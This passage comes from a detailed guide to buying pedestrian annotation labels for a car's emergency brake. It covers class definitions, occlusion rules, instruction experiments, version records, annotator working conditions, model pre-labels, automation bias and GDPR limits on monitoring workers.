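In the invented purchase, one team left most wheelchair users without a box because it took "pedestrian" to mean someone on foot. Published class definitions show how easily this could happen. *Mixed Signals* (Luo, 2025), a driving dataset, defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot. *nuScenes* (Caesar, 2020), a widely used dataset, has a separate class for wheelchair users but maps it to "void" for the detection task, so the task does not count them as pedestrians. Either choice may suit a research dataset, but a customer buying labels for an emergency brake needs a definition that includes wheelchair users and has to write it into the instructions.

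### What the instructions have to settle

The table lists what usable instructions contain, with wording that the Tier-1 in the invented purchase might choose.

| Item | Possible wording for the emergency brake |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "These labels train and test a brake that must stop for people on or near the road." |
| Class definition | "Pedestrian: any person walking, standing, sitting, lying down or using a wheelchair." |
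| Minimum size | "Label every person whose full height is at least 25 pixels." |
| Occlusion | "Draw the box around the whole person and estimate the hidden edges." |
| Tolerance | "A visible edge may be off by 2 pixels or 5 per cent of the person's height, whichever is more." |
| Doubt | "If you cannot tell whether it is a person, draw the box and choose 'unclear'." |
| Whom to ask | "Send cases that the rules do not cover to the project lead, who replies within a working day." |
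| Examples | Pictures of right and wrong labels for each boundary case |

Knowing what the labels are for helps annotators with cases that nobody foresaw. A machine-learning expert at a Tier-1 supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators often do not understand why they are labelling something, and think they would do it better if they knew what the data would train. The instructions still need to define their terms. A researcher in the same interviews described instructions that asked for "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining the word, and annotators interpreted it differently. A label on a person walking in an enclosed corridor above the street is no use for emergency braking, but the Caltech pedestrian dataset includes one, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, points out.

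The customer can derive the minimum size from the distance at which its system must react. With the camera from the earlier distance example, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.75 metres tall appears 25 pixels high at 70 metres. Some datasets use a different criterion. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the makers of nuScenes discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, because the object was probably hidden or far away. If a customer's brake relies on a camera, this rule would remove labels for people whom the camera can see.

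The instructions should state tolerances as numbers that suit the object's size. A perception expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues about clients who insist on "pixel-perfect accuracy" and give a 10-pixel margin as an example. Ten pixels is a quarter of the width of a pedestrian who is 40 pixels wide, but more than the width of one who is eight pixels wide. The nuScenes team set a clearer limit for its road maps, where checkers accepted an error of one pixel, equal to 10 centimetres.

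### A person on a scooter, partly hidden by a van

Annotation companies and dataset makers disagree on how to classify scooter riders. The *Private Docs Introduction* from Scale, a large annotation provider, has a class "wheeled pedestrian" for people on non-motorised scooters, skateboards, roller skates and Segways, and excludes motor scooters. An electric kick scooter has a motor, but its rider stands on it as on a Segway, so annotators could read the definition as including or excluding that rider. Luo puts electric scooters in a class for portable personal mobility vehicles. Caesar maps "personal mobility" to void.

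Suppose a frame in the invented purchase shows someone standing on an electric scooter behind a parked van. From head to road, the person would take up 120 pixels, but the van hides the lowest 50, including the legs, the wheels and the deck. The handlebar is just visible. The instructions contain this rule:

> Draw a box around every relevant pedestrian. Label riders as cyclists. Label partly hidden people if they are clearly visible.

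Three careful annotators could all follow the rule and still produce different results. Anna sees a standing person and draws a "pedestrian" box around the visible part. Ben notices the handlebar, chooses "cyclist" and extends the box down to the road. Chloe decides that someone behind a van is not clearly visible and draws nothing.

The customer now revises it:

> 1. A person standing on a kick scooter, with or without a motor, is a "pedestrian". This also applies while the scooter is moving. A person on a bicycle is a "cyclist".
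> 2. Set the attribute "vehicle" to "none", "kick scooter" or "cannot tell". If you cannot tell whether the person is on foot, on a scooter or on a bicycle, choose "pedestrian" and "cannot tell".
> 3. Draw the box from the top of the head to the road, as if the van were not there. Leave out the scooter.
> 4. Label the person if you can see the head or at least a quarter of the body.

| Annotator | Label under the vague rule | Label under the revised rule |
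|---|---|---|
| Anna | Pedestrian, 40 × 70 pixels | Pedestrian, 40 × 120 pixels, kick scooter |
| Ben | Cyclist, 50 × 120 pixels | Pedestrian, 40 × 120 pixels, kick scooter |
| Chloe | No box | Pedestrian, 40 × 120 pixels, cannot tell |

Under the vague rule, Anna's and Ben's boxes share only 47 per cent of the area they cover together, even ignoring the different classes. Under the revised rule, the annotators still disagree about the scooter, but they now disagree about an attribute instead of the class and the box, which does less harm. The customer can also use the attribute to move the scooter riders that annotators recognised into a separate class later, without sending the images back.

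The occlusion rule makes a large difference to the distance estimate. In its public driving dataset, Waymo draws camera boxes around only the visible parts of objects, which works if the software gets distances from lidar. The brake in the earlier example estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box. If the person's head is 1.75 metres above the road, the person is 14.6 metres away, and a box around their whole body would end 96 pixels below the horizon. Anna's box ends 50 pixels higher, which would put the person 30 metres away.

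A common alternative is to tell annotators that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian and anyone else on a vehicle is a rider. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes this rule and shows where it fails. The rule settles the case of a cyclist waiting at a traffic light, but annotators often cannot see the feet. In the van example, the class would depend on the part of the person that the van hides.

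### What practitioners report about requirements

Saeeda and colleagues' November 2025 paper on annotation requirements draws on the same interviews as their error taxonomy, so it does not independently confirm the taxonomy. They group the difficulties into gaps in the coverage of edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistencies and a lack of resources. Edge cases came up in 16 of 19 interviews, which again shows how common the concern is, not how often errors occur.

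One of their examples is whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. In nuScenes, construction workers do count. Teams often discover such gaps only during annotation and then revise the rules, so frames labelled before and after a revision follow different versions. The researchers also found that annotators had to adapt to changes without updated documents or training. A validation expert at an OEM described a requirement that had changed while the annotation tool did not support the change. Annotators cannot apply the revised rule above, for example, if the tool has no field for "kick scooter".

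It is hard to cover edge cases without making the instructions too long. A data scientist at a Tier-1 called it "contradictory" to want concise guidelines that also include every detail. Trying to include every detail leads to documents like the 140 pages the perception expert objected to. At 300 words a page, that is 42,000 words, or nearly three hours of reading, and no annotator will remember all of it while working through thirty boxes. Schwirten and colleagues also say that beyond a certain length, the guide itself becomes a source of errors. It is less clear how common such long documents are. In their requirements paper, Saeeda and colleagues write that guidelines often exceed 140 pages, but they cite a work from 2020 for this, not their interviews.

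The conflict is smaller if annotators don't have to read everything in advance. They could learn a few pages of general rules and look up the entry on scooters when they meet one. Practitioners told Saeeda and colleagues that they recommend something similar, with tooltips and pictures inside the annotation tool. If the provider simplifies the instructions, as the perception expert's company does, the customer should ask for that version and approve it, because annotators use it. Cutting 140 pages to 20 could easily remove a sentence about wheelchairs.

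A quality expert at a Tier-2 described testing guidelines with annotators and refining them based on their feedback. In the invented purchase, the Tier-1 could give ten annotators the same 50 difficult frames, rewrite the rules that led to different labels, and repeat the test with ten other people. This would probably have exposed the problem with the scooter rule within a day. But such practices may not be routine. A researcher at another Tier-1 said that defining annotation requirements is still "mostly an ad hoc process", and Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Data Annotation* that these requirements appear inconsistently defined or informal.

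### Experiments with different instructions

Researchers have to give different instructions to comparable annotators to measure how much labels improve with better instructions, which interviews cannot show. The largest such experiment comes from surgery. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had annotators outline instruments in images from keyhole operations. They hired 156 annotators from four professional companies and 708 workers from the crowd platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each annotator used one of three sets of instructions, and all five providers received every set.

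| Instructions | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words | Common cases |
| Extended text | 10 slides, 446 words | Also counterexamples and uncommon cases |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | Also pictures, including pictures of rare cases |

The researchers compared the outlines with high-quality reference outlines. They counted an image as a severe error if at least one instrument had no overlap with its reference, for instance because the annotator had missed it. The longer text made almost no difference to severe errors, with a median increase of 0.4 per cent across the five providers. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at every provider, by 14 to 52 per cent (median 34 per cent). Most of the improvement came from difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, the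 pictures did not significantly improve the outline.

This supports putting pictures of boundary cases in the instructions, but the experiment does not isolate their effect, because the version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the extended text. The annotation company understand.ai supplied the annotations and funded part of the work, and the lead researcher had been its employee. However, the company had no obvious interest in the finding about pictures, since that finding puts much of the responsibility for good labels on the customer.

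*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same surgical dataset, compared better instructions with the checks that annotation companies carry out before delivery. Annotators who had the illustrated instructions but no check on their work did much better than those who had the minimal text and whose work a quality worker then corrected. The quality workers had the same minimal text, which may explain why they could correct so little.

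Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, 2023) tested how precise a rule has to be. They randomly assigned 307 people from an online platform to three versions of the instructions and asked them whether 100 building entrances were barrier-free. One group learned only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help. A second group received incomplete rules, which allowed no steps except a small doorstep where technically necessary and required ramps to be easy and safe to use. The third group received the full rules, which also limited doorsteps to a height of 2 centimetres and required ramps to have a handrail.

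Annotators with the full rules gave the correct answer in 85.6 per cent of cases, compared with 76.8 per cent for the incomplete rules and 74.9 per cent for the vague standard. The incomplete rules were therefore little better than the vague standard, although annotators took about as long per image as with the full rules. One of the researchers had created the answer key using the full rules, so part of the gap arose because the other groups could not know, for instance, that a ramp needed a handrail. The experiment therefore measured how well people reproduce a definition rather than how carefully they look. This still matters to a customer, because annotators cannot be expected to guess the customer's definition of a pedestrian either.

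The two experiments' results seem to conflict on whether more text helps. Laux and colleagues added two details that determined the correct label for many of the images, and they kept the rules on screen during the task. Rädsch and colleagues added general explanations and uncommon cases, spread over ten slides. Extra text plausibly helps when it settles a common case and annotators can find it when they need it, though neither team tested this.

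The finding that transfers best to driving data is that annotators do not fill gaps in the rules as the customer would. Pictures in the instructions probably also help with difficult driving images, since people behind vans or in the dark pose a similar problem. The size of the effects does not carry over. The surgical annotators outlined instruments and did not have to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists. Each professional labelled only 72 images and could not ask questions about the instructions, whereas annotators on a driving project may work for months, ask questions and learn from the answers. Neither experiment used pre-labels or instructions anywhere near 140 pages long.

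A more recent experiment used driving images but changed the tool, not the instructions. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a randomised test in which 120 people reviewed a model's boxes on KITTI images. Half of them also saw where the model was unsure about a box's position. Their boxes were more accurate and took no more time to correct, but the difference in accuracy lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for the quality of the model's first boxes. Customers who want a comparable test of rules on scooters or wheelchairs would still have to run their own.

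### Can instructions ever be complete?

The quality expert who tests guidelines with annotators thinks the guidelines cannot be made unambiguous, because images are "inherently ambiguous". Schwirten and colleagues agree that no finite set of rules will cover every case. Their paper distinguishes two causes of doubt. An annotator may be unable to tell what an image shows, for example because a distant shape is blurred, or may see the object clearly but not know which class it belongs to. Better rules can resolve only the second kind of doubt, for example by specifying the class for a scooter rider.

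Instructions can still specify what annotators should enter when they do not know. Schwirten and colleagues use the question of whether an object is a human being, to which annotators can answer "yes", "no" or that they cannot tell. If *s* is the share of annotators who give a definite answer and *r* is the share of "yes" among those answers, the ambiguity of the object is

*α* = 1 − *s* × |2*r* − 1|.

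The ambiguity is 0 if everyone says yes or everyone says no, and 1 if the definite answers split evenly or nobody can tell. If six of ten annotators say yes, two say no and two cannot tell, then *s* is 0.8, *r* is 0.75 and the ambiguity is 0.6. Asking ten people about each of 3 million boxes would be far too expensive, but a customer could do it for a selection of difficult ones.

One way to handle ambiguous objects is to remove them. Reviewers did this for *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset about driving decisions, so that nobody had to force a label on cases that remained ambiguous. Schwirten and colleagues tested how removal affects a pedestrian detector. They used a model to score each object's ambiguity, then trained the detector with and without the objects that scored 0.65 or more. The detector trained without them raised fewer false alarms and did better overall, but it found slightly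 fewer pedestrians and did worse on the test with heavily hidden ones. Ambiguous objects are often partly hidden, so the filter had removed many examples that could have helped the detector learn to recognise such people. Two of the four researchers work for Quality Match, a data-quality company, but this result also shows the limits of filtering.

For the emergency brake, it is safer to keep these objects and mark them. The engineers can then decide separately whether to use them in training and how to score them in a test. But the mark needs a clear definition. The Caltech dataset labels doubtful cases "person?", and according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes*, the criterion for that label is unclear. Annotators in a hurry could also use "unclear" to avoid difficult work. If they marked 1,000 of the 21,000 pedestrians in the test frames as unclear and the engineers left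 those out of the score, the brake could pass without detecting them. The customer should therefore ask how often each team uses the mark.

The objection is correct that instructions cannot cover every case, but they should still be specific. Rules for scooters, wheelchairs and hidden legs remove doubts that do not come from the image. If annotators mark the doubts that remain, the customer can see where the labels are weak.

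### Records that the instructions were in use

The customer needs records from the labelling work itself to check whether annotators followed the instructions, and it may not get them unless it asks. Fong and colleagues write that providers typically do not reveal how they assure quality, and that Scale AI labelled nuScenes with several rounds of "undocumented quality assurance". The nuScenes team checked the bounding boxes itself and found missing labels, among other problems.

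In the invented purchase of 100 batches of 1,000 frames, suppose an annotator working on batch 38 asks how to label someone on an electric scooter. The log of questions and rulings should contain the question, the image, the answer, the date and the name of the person who decided. If the answer changes the rule for everyone, it goes into a new version of the instructions, say version 1.4, and the version history records what changed and why. The subcontractor's teams also need the ruling, and they will not see it if it is only sent to one annotator in a chat message.

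The provider then has to record which version applied to each batch. The head of research at a Tier-1 supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that companies need this record to know "which batch followed which version of the rules", and that version conflicts had destroyed 15 per cent of their 3D point-cloud labels. Some tools keep the record automatically. According to *Annotation Instructions*, in Kognic's documentation, a manager can edit a draft but not a published version, and a version used in production stays unchanged, so the company can later see which one applied to a given label. Each version also includes tool settings, one of which prevents annotators from drawing outside a chosen region. The customer should ask for these settings along with the text, because a region limit can leave out pedestrians even if the written rules include them.

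Test results are better evidence than a version number for showing that annotators have read the new rule. Before starting on batch 41, each annotator could label 20 images with known answers, several of them showing scooter riders. The provider should record each person's score, test date and instruction version, and what happened to those who failed. Annotators who join later need the same test.

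The first 40 batches still follow the old rule. They contain about 80,000 pedestrian boxes, and if one pedestrian in a hundred is on a scooter, the change affects about 800 people. The provider cannot find all of them by searching the existing labels. Ben labelled his rider as a cyclist and Chloe drew no box, so somebody has to look at the images again. The relabelling record should list the batches searched, the search method and the number of labels changed. If the customer decides that relabelling is too expensive, it should record that decision and keep those batches out of the test data.

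The customer can compare these records with the delivered labels. From batch 41 onwards, each batch should contain about 20 pedestrians with the attribute "kick scooter" or "cannot tell". If one of the subcontractor's teams delivers ten batches with none, when about 200 would be normal, that team has probably never seen version 1.4, unless its recordings come from roads without scooters.

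## Who or what made the labels, and what should the supplier disclose about it?

If one of the subcontractor's teams delivers ten batches with no kick scooters labelled, the customer needs to know who is on that team, how they trained and whether a model drew the bounding boxes. The label files contain none of this, so the customer has to ask the supplier.

### In-house teams, annotation companies and crowd platforms

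The table compares typical arrangements, though individual suppliers can differ a good deal.

| | In-house team | Annotation company | Crowd platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers can teach annotators directly | The company trains people for each project | Often a short online tutorial and a test |
| Domain knowledge | Perception engineers are close by | Mostly non-specialists who learn on the job | Varies from one worker to the next |
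| Turnover | Depends on the employer | Can be high, especially if contracts end with projects | Workers come and go between tasks |
| Pay | Salary or hourly wage | Usually a wage, sometimes with quotas | An amount per task |
| Oversight | Daily contact with the people who use the labels | The company's own supervisors | Mainly software checks and ratings |
| Records | Rules may exist only in people's memories | Logs in the labelling tool | Logs for each account, which may not match a person |

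In-house labelling is not always better documented than outsourced labelling. Internal teams may pass on rules only in meetings, as the machine-learning expert at an OEM told Saeeda and colleagues. If the Tier-1 in the invented purchase labels its test frames itself, it should keep the same records that it demands from its provider.

In a 2024 experiment on surgical images, Rädsch and colleagues compared four annotation companies with a crowd platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. About a fifth of the images from the platform were spam, meaning that workers had deliberately submitted worthless outlines to collect the payment. The companies delivered no spam. With spam excluded, the share of images without severe errors was more than twice as high for the companies as for the platform. The companies' work cost between 24.5 and 81.5 per cent as much as the crowd work. The researchers had admitted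 only crowd workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and an acceptance rate of 98 per cent, so a good rating on the platform did not guarantee honest work.

The experiment did not include an in-house team. All four companies had a solid record with large projects, so a customer can't assume that an unknown subcontractor would do as well.

### Budgets, deadlines and pay

Several practitioners told Saeeda and colleagues how money and deadlines had changed the work. These are individual accounts, and the researchers did not measure the effects.

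A quality expert at an annotation company described the case in which manual checks fell from 10 to 5 per cent. Suppose an annotator in the hypothetical purchase misreads a rule and mislabels 20 of the 1,000 frames in a batch. If reviewers check 100 random frames (10 per cent), there is about a 12 per cent chance that they see none of those 20. If they check only 50 (5 per cent), the chance rises to about 35 per cent.

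The same expert said the company relies on "non-specialists who need extensive training". A data scientist at a Tier-1 said the pay is too low to attract domain experts, and that fixing errors caused by tight budgets costs three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. If that is right, a customer that saves 20 per cent on each box loses that saving once the cheaper process gets about seven more boxes in every hundred wrong. A research engineer at another Tier-1 said that saving days on annotation had led to months of debugging.

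*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of text annotation, reports that strict viewing-time limits lower annotators' performance and satisfaction, and that long sessions without breaks tire them and make their answers more variable. It also warns against paying the same for every item when some are harder. At 10 US cents a frame and three seconds a box, an annotator earns 12 dollars an hour on frames with ten boxes but only 2 dollars an hour on frames with sixty. Annotators therefore have most reason to rush the crowded frames, which probably contain the most pedestrians.

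Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks for which they were not adequately trained. The survey did not focus on driving data, and it recorded workers' opinions rather than measuring their errors. The union campaigns for better conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

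It is less clear that paying more improves labels. A quality expert suggested to Saeeda and colleagues that bonuses for quality might help with edge cases. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus on people who checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of the 2,784 participants could win 75 pence on top of £1.95 if they were among the most accurate tenth. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy. A bonus that was larger or easier to win might work, but the researchers also cite studies in which higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels. A customer therefore cannot treat a high price per label as evidence of quality.

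Low pay can be a legal and ethical problem regardless of its effect on the labels. SOMO, a research organisation that studies multinational companies, cites a 2025 investigation by the news site Equal Times in which workers in the Philippines reported earning less than the legal minimum wage for labelling data for Google's self-driving division through Scale AI. Scale AI has told AFP, in an article Dawn published, that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates.

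### What a further subcontractor can hide

Suppose the provider in the invented purchase labels 70 per cent of the frames and misses 1 per cent of the pedestrians, while its subcontractor labels the rest and misses 5 per cent. The provider can truthfully report an average miss rate of 2.2 per cent. The customer would not know that some batches have five times the miss rate of others, or which batches to keep out of the test data.

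A subcontractor may have its own supervisors, training and version of the instructions. If it hires another company, even the supplier may not know who did the work. The customer therefore needs a record that names each company and the batches it handled.

On crowd platforms, the person labelling the data may not be the person named on the account. A reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* joined a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", after Remotasks, Scale AI's annotation platform. Its administrator, who had a Kenyan phone number, offered verified accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines on Outlier, another Scale AI platform. Another member wanted someone in Spain to open an account for him to use or possibly sell. AlgorithmWatch found no sign that the group was officially connected to Remotasks. If someone buys an account whose original owner passed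 a qualification test, the result doesn't show whether the buyer can do the work.

### What to disclose about the people

The following table lists what the Tier-1 should ask for. Whether it may check the answers on site depends on its contract.

| Information | A usable answer | A problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Every company that stores, blurs, pre-labels, labels or checks the recordings, and its batches | A subcontractor that the customer did not know about |
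| Sites | City and country, or "from home" | Annotators unfamiliar with local traffic, or recordings on private computers |
| Headcount | Annotators and reviewers in each team, month by month | One reviewer for sixty annotators |
| Training | Hours, content and language | One general course for every project |
| Qualification tests | Questions, pass mark, dates and number of attempts | People who repeated the same test until they passed |
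| Turnover | Share of annotators who left each month, and who replaced them | A team that has changed since the test |
| Time per item | Median and spread for crowded and nearly empty frames | Crowded frames that annotators finished in a few seconds |

A team's headcount can stay the same while its members change. If 5 per cent of a team of 100 leave each month and the company replaces them, only about 60 of the original annotators remain after ten months. If the test took place only at the start, the other 40 or so may never have taken it. An annotation expert told Saeeda and colleagues that preparing new annotators separately for each project takes a lot of time, so a supplier under pressure could be tempted to shorten that preparation.

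Time per item is useful mainly for finding extreme cases. Rädsch and colleagues reasoned that someone who finished a job of several images in 17 seconds could not have read the instructions. But a spammer can wait before submitting, so an experienced engineer also looked at every image. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent as long on wrong answers as on right ones, about 55 seconds.

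### How software makes pre-labels

Labelling software has an advantage over the software in a car because it works on a finished recording and can use later frames. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second towards a pedestrian 70 metres away, who appears 25 pixels high in the image from the camera described earlier.

1. A detector goes through every frame. It misses the pedestrian at 70 metres but finds the same person 3.6 seconds later, at 20 metres, where the person appears 88 pixels high.
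2. A tracking program links the detections in neighbouring frames to form one track.
3. The program follows the track backwards. It uses the car's recorded movement to calculate where the person was in the earlier frames, and adds the missing boxes.
4. It smooths the track so that the boxes do not jump from frame to frame.

This works less well for a child who appears between two parked cars for half a second, because no later frame gives a better view. Smoothing can also introduce a systematic error, like the straight-line boxes in the Caltech dataset.

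Another sensor can supply the position. A program finds a group of lidar points about as tall and wide as a person, fits a 3D box around it and calculates where the corners of that box fall in the camera image. This can find people whom a camera-based detector would miss in the dark. However, the program needs the exact position and angle of the two sensors relative to each other. An error of half a degree in the recorded camera direction shifts every box by about nine pixels, enough to miss a pedestrian who is eight pixels wide. The instructions also have to specify whether to keep a label on a person whom the lidar detects but the camera image doesn't show.

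A supplier can also use a large model trained on images and text. An engineer enters a word such as "pedestrian", and the model returns boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A program removes duplicates and boxes that score below a chosen threshold, then loads the rest into the annotation tool. The experiment with automatic labels on BDD images suggested that the choice of words affects the labels.

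The threshold also determines the kind of mistake annotators must correct. The next table gives invented figures for one batch with 2,000 pedestrians, assuming that annotators delete 95 per cent of false boxes, which are easy to see, but notice only 60 per cent of the pedestrians without a box.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians without a pre-label | 200 | 100 |
| False boxes among the pre-labels | 300 | 900 |
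| Pedestrians still without a box after correction | 80 | 40 |
| False boxes left after correction | 15 | 45 |

With the lower threshold, annotators have more to delete, but half as many pedestrians remain unlabelled. A supplier that wants to save time would choose the higher threshold, and the customer could not tell this from the delivered labels.

Annotators then correct the boxes in the tool. Some workflows save more time by sending them only the boxes with low confidence, so nobody checks the others. Saeeda and colleagues write that people can successfully refine labels from large models given clear guidelines, validation steps and confidence thresholds.

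### When annotators accept wrong proposals

People who work with automated suggestions tend to rely on them too much, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users may follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the system does not flag. A labeller could accept a badly placed box, for example, or miss a pedestrian who has no box. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

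*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* measured how much reviewers improved a model's boxes on KITTI images. The table shows how much various boxes overlapped with reference boxes that the researchers drew.

| Boxes | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Original KITTI labels | 84.7% |
| The model's proposals | 86.9% |
| Proposals after ordinary review | 88.3% |
| Proposals after review with the model's uncertainty in colour | 89.0% |

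The proposals were slightly better placed than the original labels, and people improved them further. But reviewers without the colours tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the most uncertain ones untouched. The colours reversed this pattern. They also led reviewers to change fewer of the boxes the model was confident about, which is a risk if those boxes are wrong.

The experiment did not test whether people notice missing objects, because the score covered only objects that already had a box. Participants also could not change an object's class. When the researchers prepared their reference labels for the 97 images, they removed 41 of KITTI's 566 boxes and added 430, almost all of them around cars that were small, partly hidden or at the edge of the image. Labels can therefore omit many objects even when the existing boxes are well placed.

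Beck and colleagues' experiment shows which wrong proposals people are likely to accept. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions, each with a figure "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of errors that they had to apply a definition from the instructions to see. Because there were only ten tables, this last result is based on very few cases, but it is relevant to the wheelchair problem. A labelling model that has learned another customer's definition of "pedestrian" makes the same kind of mistake.

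Half of the participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed. An annotation tool can create a similar imbalance if accepting a box takes one click and redrawing it takes ten seconds. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it.

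Both experiments recruited people online for a short task, so the results may exaggerate the problem for professional annotators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias mostly in studies of crowd workers who had no stake in the task. The four studies without automation bias all involved experts doing work like their own. Annotators on a driving project fall somewhere in between, since they practise the task every day but may have quotas and may not know what the labels are for.

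### When two models miss the same people

Pre-labels are a particular problem in test data, because the labelling model and the model under test may miss the same pedestrians. If annotators do not add the missing boxes, the measured detection rate will be too high, as in the earlier example with 1,000 unlabelled pedestrians.

Let *a* be the share of pedestrians without a label, *b* the share that the model under test misses, and *c* the share to which both apply. The measured detection rate is then

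(1 − *a* − *b* + *c*) / (1 − *a*).

Suppose 5 per cent of pedestrians have no label and the model under test misses 8 per cent of all pedestrians, so its true detection rate is 92 per cent. If the model's misses are independent of the missing labels, 0.4 per cent of pedestrians are both unlabelled and missed by the model, and the detection rate measured against the labels is also 92 per cent. If the model misses half of the unlabelled pedestrians, the measured rate rises to 94.2 per cent. If it misses all of them, the measured rate is 96.8 per cent, and the model passes a test that requires 95 per cent.

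Two models are likely to miss the same objects if they were trained on the same public datasets, or if one is an earlier version of the other. A customer that supplies its own model's output as pre-labels, as Zenseact does, needs to watch for this. If it trains its next model on the corrected labels, any omissions the annotators did not notice carry over to that model, which may then produce the next round of pre-labels.

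Pre-labels from lidar help with some mistakes that are specific to cameras, but not all of them. Someone in dark clothing at night is hard to see in an image and may also reflect little laser light. A more reliable precaution is to have people label some of the test frames without seeing any pre-labels, then compare the results. Comparing two annotators who corrected the same pre-labels is not a substitute. Beck and colleagues point out that their agreement may overestimate quality, because the same proposals influenced both.

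### What to disclose about the models

Developers who follow vehicle safety standards also have to consider whether they can trust their software tools, and a labelling model can introduce errors like any other tool. For the labels themselves, the Tier-1 in the invented purchase should ask for the following:

- the name and version of every model or program that proposed labels, with the batches it processed
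- the data on which the model trained, and the definition of "pedestrian" in those data
- the sensors and later frames that the software used
- the text prompts and the confidence threshold for each class
- a mark on every label that no person saw
- the share of pre-labels that annotators moved, reclassified or deleted, and the number of boxes they added, by class and team.

The supplier has to define when a label counts as seen by a person. If someone opens a frame with thirty boxes for two seconds, that should not count as thirty human checks. Labels that no person has seen may be good enough for training data, but the Tier-1 should keep them out of the test set unless it has checked them separately.

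An overall correction rate can hide errors in small groups that matter for safety. A batch of 30,000 boxes contains about 25 wheelchair users, so correcting all of their labels rather than none changes the overall rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The supplier therefore needs to report the correction rate for each of these groups separately.

A low correction rate may also mean either that the model is good or that the annotators are inattentive. Comparing teams can help. Suppose two teams receive randomly chosen frames from the same recordings, and one corrects 9 per cent of pedestrian pre-labels while the other corrects 1 per cent. The frames are unlikely to explain the difference. Either the first team is making unnecessary changes or the second is accepting wrong boxes, and checking some of the corrections should show which.

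These disclosures cover only the models the supplier knows about. An annotator with a demanding quota could upload a frame to a public AI service and copy the boxes it returns. The log would then record a model's output as hand-drawn labels, which might miss the same objects as the model under test. The annotator would also have sent another company the frame, which may show people's faces or come from an unreleased sensor.

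The supplier can sometimes detect such copying from frames that two people label independently and without pre-labels. If hand-drawn edges vary with a standard deviation of about two pixels, two annotators will choose the same pixel for one edge about 14 per cent of the time and match on all four edges in only about one box in 2,500. If a tenth of their boxes match exactly, both probably used the same model. The check fails if they used different models or adjusted the boxes afterwards, so the supplier should also prevent image downloads and ask annotators which tools they use. If the supplier only bans these models, annotators may keep using them without saying so, especially if they cannot meet the quota by hand.

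### How far these records may go

Test scores, working times and correction rates describe individual annotators as well as labels. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies may collect and use such personal data. A dispute over where those limits lie began in October 2026.

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has filed five complaints against Scale AI over its platform Outlier, where freelancers mostly write prompts and rate chatbot answers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers through invasive biometric checks. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that the complaints went to the data protection authorities of France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria.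 The complaints concern advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, repeated face scans by the identity-checking company Persona, and requests for personal data that Scale AI allegedly never answered.

Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, with keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that supported the complaints, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. No authority had ruled on the allegations when Rijo's article appeared in late October. Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and said that it discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent.

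Although the case does not concern driving data, a customer might want similar identity checks, because they are meant to stop the trade in accounts that AlgorithmWatch described. The advertising trackers have nothing to do with label quality. A customer that demands proof of who did the work could push a supplier towards more face scans. The customer should ask how and how often the supplier verifies identity, but does not need to receive the scans or identity documents.

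Most of the records in this section can be much less intrusive. To measure time per item, the tool only has to store when an annotator opened and submitted a frame. To find all the labels made by someone who misunderstood a rule, the customer needs only a code such as "annotator 417", while the provider keeps the list of names. The code is still personal data for the provider, which can link it to a person. Team averages reveal less about individuals, unless the team has only two or three members.

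The supplier should tell annotators what data it records about them, who receives that data and when the supplier deletes it, and should let them see their own records. Access can also improve the records. For example, an annotator who sees a correction rate of zero for a week spent on a broken tool can explain the figure before the customer mistakes it for carelessness.

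## What do the supplier's own quality figures prove?

A supplier may prefer to sum up its long records of test scores, working times and correction rates in one percentage. A research engineer at a Tier-1 company told Saeeda and colleagues about a requirement for 95 per cent accuracy, which people checked entirely by hand. Labels that meet such a requirement can be excellent or dangerous, depending on what the supplier counted.

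### What "95% accuracy" can mean

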